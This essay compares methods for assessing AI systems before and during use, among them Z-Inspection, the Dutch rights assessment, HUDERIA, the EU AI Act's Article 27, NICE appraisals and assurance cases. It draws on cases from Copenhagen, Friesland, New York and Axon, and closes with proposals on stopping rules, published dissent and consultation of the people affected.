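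The assess phase began with descriptions of how callers, dispatchers and ambulance crews would encounter the software. The experts then listed ethical, technical and legal problems in their own words. They found so many that, by their own account, they would have continued "interminably". To finish, they matched each problem to the four principles and seven requirements in the EU guidelines. Four working groups did this separately to keep one person's opinion from swaying everyone, then merged their lists in a workshop.

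The experts recorded that one Copenhagen study favoured the software and the other found no measurable benefit from its alerts. In the merged list, this conflict became an issue called "Utility of the System", under the principle of preventing harm. The experts asked how much improvement would justify using the software in practice, but did not answer the question.

They also recorded that the software missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a strong dialect. Dispatchers often handled these calls better because some of them spoke several languages. The experts called the resulting tension between fairness and accuracy a "true dilemma", a label they gave to eight of their nine tensions. They meant that any AI system for the task would face it, whereas the term usually means a conflict that nobody can avoid. Their own recommendations included training the software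 on more varied calls, which might make it both fairer and more accurate.

The experts noted that the software lacked the CE certificate that EU rules require for medical devices. They thought the software very likely counted as a medical device, but they did not rule on whether the emergency service was breaking the law. They advised the service to ask the Danish authorities.

The resolve phase produces recommendations. The preliminary ones for Copenhagen included explaining the alerts to dispatchers and warning them about calls unlike those in the training data. None covered whether the service should keep using the software. Zicari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make an organisation follow their advice.

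Matching problems to a fixed list also loses information. The merged list includes the false claim that dispatchers had no part in the design, although the same article describes workshops in which they helped to design the alert. The team had not yet completed the later step of checking such claims. Prégent and Grinbaum's training framework includes a similar exercise. They report that early participants struggled to match issues to requirements and that the result depends partly on the evaluator's judgment. *Auditing of AI* (2024) describes Z-Inspection as a structured way for experts to reach agreement. Seeking agreement helps when experts have misunderstood one another, but a group that has to produce one list may drop an objection that only a few members share.

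### A more accurate map in Friesland

Z-Inspection had a clearer effect in Friesland, a Dutch province that wanted to monitor its heathland with satellite images. The province's software maps where grass is replacing heather, which can be a sign of too much nitrogen in the soil. Nitrogen is a sensitive subject for Dutch farmers because they may face stricter rules if the maps show a problem. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment, which ran from May 2022 to January 2023.

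The technical experts found the software's maps 80% accurate, compared with 65% for maps made by people, according to Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*. They still judged the software not ready for use. The training dataset was small, and they could not reliably estimate how the software would perform in other conditions, because surveyors checked the vegetation on the ground only once every 12 years. Ecologists doubted that two species of grass were enough to indicate nitrogen levels. The experts on ethics and rights found no direct infringement, but they warned that stricter rules based on the maps could limit farmers' freedom.

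Boonstra and colleagues recommended that the province not use the software in decisions about individuals, such as permits, given the software's current limitations. When they published their report, policy makers were not using it at all, partly because of these findings and partly because it was still experimental. The province had begun to test how well the software worked on areas and years outside its training data. The province called the assessment useful but intensive and time-consuming, and wanted guidelines for deciding which projects need one.

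### The Dutch rights assessment

The Friesland team combined Z-Inspection with the Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), the method Amsterdam followed in one of its reviews of Smart Check. The team discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, how the algorithm works and how staff will use the results. Boonstra and colleagues summarise the part on rights in seven steps:

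1. Does the algorithm affect a fundamental right?
2. Does specific legislation apply?
3. How serious is the infringement?
4. What is the algorithm meant to achieve?
5. Is it suitable for that purpose?
6. Is it necessary, or would a milder measure do?
7. Is the purpose important enough to justify the infringement?

The last four steps of the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) closely follow the proportionality test, but the organisation applies them to its own project. If public values conflict, the ministry writes, "a comparative assessment must be made between them". The team need only note the conflict early in the process, and returns to it in steps 5 to 7. If a clash between rights remains, "a choice may need to be made". The ministry does not rank the values or specify what the choice should be.

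The team completes the method successfully only if all the answers are satisfactory and the rights assessment is positive. Otherwise, it has to reduce the harm or find an alternative and go through the questions again. But the person chiefly responsible for the assessment is the commissioning client, who wants the algorithm, so the client and the team decide how strict this requirement is.

In Friesland, the team used only steps 1 and 3 and left the other questions to the wider discussion. It found the method's four-level scale of seriousness too complex and replaced it with suggestions for reducing harm. That was reasonable for a map of heathland that contained no personal data. But for a system like Smart Check, a team can hardly judge whether the purpose justifies an infringement without first judging how serious the infringement is.

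The Friesland team also usefully considered rights that the software might promote, such as the right to a healthy environment. It treated that benefit as a claim that needed evidence.

Another Dutch form, the Government of the Netherlands' *AI Impact assessment 2.0* (2024), requires staff to complete the assessment before a system goes into production, even for a pilot. The rule doesn't cover what they should do about a conflict they find.

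### HUDERIA and the EU's rights assessment

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, sets out its own method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The method is not binding, and organisations may use only parts of it. An organisation using it analyses the risks, consults the people affected if it considers this appropriate, assesses the likely harm in more detail and plans how to reduce it.

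HUDERIA includes "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better. Its users consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights. If the organisation accepts a finding of incompatibility, the finding works as a veto and the remaining steps become unnecessary. HUDERIA sets no fixed threshold, and authorities or project teams choose whether to express risks in numbers, words or both.

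Users also consider whether similar systems might do more harm together than separately, which a proportionality test can miss.

In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues used HUDERIA alongside Z-Inspection in South Korea to assess software that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. To save time, they had AI draft answers to HUDERIA's questions about risk. The drafts raised points that the experts had missed, but some were too general, and checking and adapting them took the experts considerable work. The team concluded that the software was not yet ready for clinical use, mainly because of concerns about accuracy and accountability. They also found that the two methods complemented each other, though one of the authors works for the Council of Europe.

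Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a rights assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using most stand-alone high-risk systems, they will have to describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm, how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They will then have to notify a national authority. The EU has postponed this duty, along with others, to December 2027.

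The Dutch government has already revised its own assessment to match Article 27, according to its website NL Digital Government. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns organisations not to reduce the new duty to a checklist.

Article 27 has no rule for a conflict between a system's benefits and people's rights. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed requiring an organisation that could not find a way to reduce the risks to refrain from using the system and inform the authority. The final Act left this rule out. An organisation can therefore describe a serious risk, notify the authority and still use the system, unless another rule forbids it or the authority intervenes.

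### A committee that has to reach a decision

Health systems use health technology assessment to decide whether a treatment or device is worth paying for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this with committees that include clinicians, health economists and lay members. Researchers review the evidence, and patients, doctors and companies comment on it. The committee normally decides by consensus and publishes its reasons. Companies and patient groups can appeal against NICE's full appraisals, which are mostly of medicines, if they think the process was unfair or the conclusion was unreasonable given the evidence.

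These appraisals use a numerical guide based on the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which equals one year of life in full health. For many years, NICE generally considered a treatment good value if each extra QALY cost less than £20,000 to £30,000. In December 2025 the government announced that this range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000.

Suppose an alarm for hospital patients costs £1.2 million more than current care. If it gains 40 QALYs, each QALY costs £30,000. If it gains only 10, each costs £120,000, however accurate the alarm is. The committee also considers how uncertain the evidence is and whether the calculation leaves out important benefits. If the committee recommends the treatment, the health service normally has to fund it within three months.

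NICE has used a more flexible process for some AI products. In 2023 it found that software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays needed more research before the health service could use it. In January 2025 it allowed hospitals to use four products that look for broken bones in X-rays while they collected more evidence. Conditional approval like this suits an accurate system whose benefit is still unknown. Legal checks remain separate, so good value can't make up for a lack of approval as a medical device.

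Such assessments take months and need specialists, which makes them hard to repeat for every new version of a program. The QALY calculation also covers only health, so a loss of privacy counts only if the committee considers it separately.

### Assurance cases

In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write *assurance cases*, which break a broad claim about safety into smaller claims and link each to an argument and evidence. Zicari and colleagues planned to adapt this approach to verify claims about the Copenhagen software. Part of a case for its alerts might look like this:

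- *Claim:* The alerts help dispatchers to recognise more cardiac arrests.
- *Argument:* The model recognises arrests that dispatchers miss, and dispatchers act on its alerts.
- *Evidence:* In the 2019 study, the model recognised 117 arrests that dispatchers had missed.
- *Doubt:* The randomised trial found no significant improvement, so nobody has shown that dispatchers act on the alerts often enough.

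Engineers call a doubt like this a *defeater*. The author has to answer it with evidence, narrow the claim or openly accept that the doubt remains. The emergency service could narrow its claim to "the model recognises more arrests than dispatchers do", which is true but not a sufficient reason to install the software.

An assurance case shows exactly where the two studies disagree, but it has no rule for trading one value against another. If the main claim requires the system to be both safe and lawful, failing either requirement defeats the claim. However, the author of the case decides what the claim requires.

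A safety case can also be done badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, and they left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

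| Method | Does it bring a disagreement into view? | Can one failure stop the system? | Who decides? | What reopens the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Inspection | Yes, experts list tensions | No | The organisation | Monitoring after launch, if the organisation agrees to it |
| Dutch rights assessment | Yes, the team notes conflicting values | Only if the team finds an answer unsatisfactory | The organisation, led by the commissioning client | A fresh assessment, which the organisation can also do for a system in use |
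| HUDERIA | Yes | Yes, if users find the system incompatible with human rights | Authorities or the project team | Changes in the system or its surroundings |
| EU rights assessment | Only risks to rights | No | The organisation, which notifies an authority | Changes in the facts that the organisation described |
| Health technology assessment (NICE) | Yes, in published reasons | Yes, if device approval is missing | A committee | New evidence |
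| Assurance case | Yes, at the claim in doubt | Yes, if the main claim depends on it | Whoever accepts the case | A new doubt or a change to the system |

### Do assessments change decisions?

Friesland is an encouraging example, but the people who describe it took part in the assessment, and nobody knows what the province would have done without it. The evidence on the Dutch rights assessment is similarly limited. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) collects lessons from 15 projects at government organisations. In the Government of the Netherlands' interview *FRAIA in Action* (2024), two of the researchers report that participants were "always positively surprised". This shows that participants were satisfied, but not how many organisations changed or abandoned an algorithm, and the report comes partly from the university that developed the method. *Responsible AI Innovation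 in the Public Sector* (Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman, 2025) sets the more modest aim of well-informed and well-documented decisions.

Outside auditors can give a less favourable picture. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for instance, had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias. The auditors did not choose the nine at random, so the result does not show that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail.

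In 2024 the Court of Audit followed up with a broader survey, in which 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they used. The survey relied on self-reporting, and some of the systems were probably harmless. It still suggests that officials fail to carry out assessments more often than they overrule them.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain software to screen job applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates between groups. If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. The employer has to publish that ratio, but the audit law lets it keep using the software whatever the ratio is, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

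Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found 18 audits, along with 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law.

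The city's enforcement did not settle the matter either. According to a 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Neither study shows whether audits make hiring fairer, which would require data on who got jobs before and after the law took effect.

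Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

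The board's advice therefore worked once and failed once, and the resignations and public criticism may have achieved what the vote had not. The earlier success was not permanent, as police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025. One company's case can't show how often boards lose such arguments, because boards that give in quietly rarely make the news.

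None of these studies compares similar projects with and without an assessment. A government with more projects than it can assess at once could draw lots to choose which ones to assess first, then count how many in each group changed, stopped or later harmed people. That would measure the effect of an assessment much better than asking participants whether they found it useful.

### Independent or in-house, binding or advisory?

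In-house assessors know the system, cost less and can suggest changes early, when they are easier to make. But they may be under pressure to approve the system if their company has already promised a launch date. Outside assessors have less to lose from reporting problems, though, as in Copenhagen, they may not get to see the model. In New York the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so even an outsider has some reason to please the client. One remedy is for a regulator to choose the auditor, charge the company a standard fee and guarantee confidential access to the system.

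Independent assessments can still be subjective. Interoperable Europe notes that Z-Inspection's results can depend on who is on the team, and that the method is hard to apply to large numbers of systems.

Advisory findings are easy to ignore, as Axon's board discovered. Zicari and colleagues see an advantage in voluntary assessments, because organisations that volunteer tend to be open to change. If the assessors could ban a system, its developers might share less information. But the organisations with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

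Whether findings should be binding depends partly on how firm the standards behind them are. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) points out that properties such as bias and robustness often have no agreed threshold for complying with the AI Act, so judging compliance will depend heavily on experts. A binding verdict then gives a small group of experts power over a question on which others might reasonably disagree. They could also block a useful system by mistake, and patients would go without it.

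A compromise is to make a few findings binding, such as a missing legal approval, and let a named executive or elected official overrule the rest, provided they publish their reasons before the system goes into use. Amsterdam moved in this direction when its executive agreed that high-risk algorithms would need its approval.

### A stopping rule fixed before the pilot

Before a pilot starts, an organisation can decide which results would make it stop. Suppose half the people a city's caseworkers flag turn out to need investigation. The city tries software until the software has flagged 200 people, and will continue only if at least 112 of them need investigation. If the software is no better than the caseworkers, it has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If 60% of the people it flags in the long run need investigation, it has about an 89% chance of passing.

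Without such a rule, officials who hope for success may check the results repeatedly and stop the pilot when they look good. If they check after every 40 flags and each check alone has a 5% chance of passing useless software, the overall chance of passing it more than doubles. Buscemi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a review of ten years of experiments in financial regulation. They want organisers to set objectives beforehand and keep negative results.

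The city also needs a limit on harm. It could, for example, end the pilot early if the software wrongly flags one group far more often than another. Chance alone can produce a large gap in small groups, so a tight limit will stop some fair systems. Loosening it will expose more people to an unfair system before anyone acts.

A fixed rule can also end a project that developers could have repaired. Smart Check may have flagged too many people only because its cut-off was too low. The city could have allowed one correction followed by a new pilot, but unlimited corrections would make the rule worthless. A stopping rule could not have resolved the objection of Amsterdam's Participation Council, which opposed the project in principle. Officials have to deal with such objections before they test anything on real applicants.

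### Published dissent and a say for the people affected

Outsiders often learn little about disagreements from official documents. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined the FDA's public summaries of AI medical devices from 2021 to 2025. Among 519 summaries with some relevant evidence, none covered all six principles of FUTURE-AI, a framework for trustworthy AI in health care. Robustness, the most commonly covered principle, appeared in 299 of them (57.6%). That share falls to about 27% if we include the 586 summaries the study excluded for having no relevant evidence. Companies may have made checks that their summaries don't mention, so these figures measure only what the public can see.

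Publishing minority opinions would help readers see which objections the majority had considered. These opinions would be most useful if dissenters stated what evidence would change their minds, because the organisation would then know what should lead it to reopen its decision. But assessors may speak less freely if they expect publicity, and lawyers may use a published doubt against the company.

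The people affected usually have the weakest position. Under HUDERIA, consulting them is optional. The Dutch ministry lists a citizen panel and an interest group only as possible participants for the early questions about an algorithm's purpose. Copenhagen's emergency service did not involve patients or callers in the design, reasoning that patients in cardiac arrest are clinically dead and that callers never see the alert. Zicari and colleagues recommended involving people who might become patients or callers.

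Consultation takes time and money, and the people who attend may not represent everyone affected. Those affected may also disagree among themselves. Some women would welcome breast screening that finds more cancers, while others would worry more about unnecessary treatment, so giving one group a veto could deny the other a benefit.

A right to a written answer before launch would be less burdensome and leave the final decision with someone the public can hold to account. Amsterdam would have had to explain to its Participation Council, before the pilot began, why it thought using so much personal data was justified.
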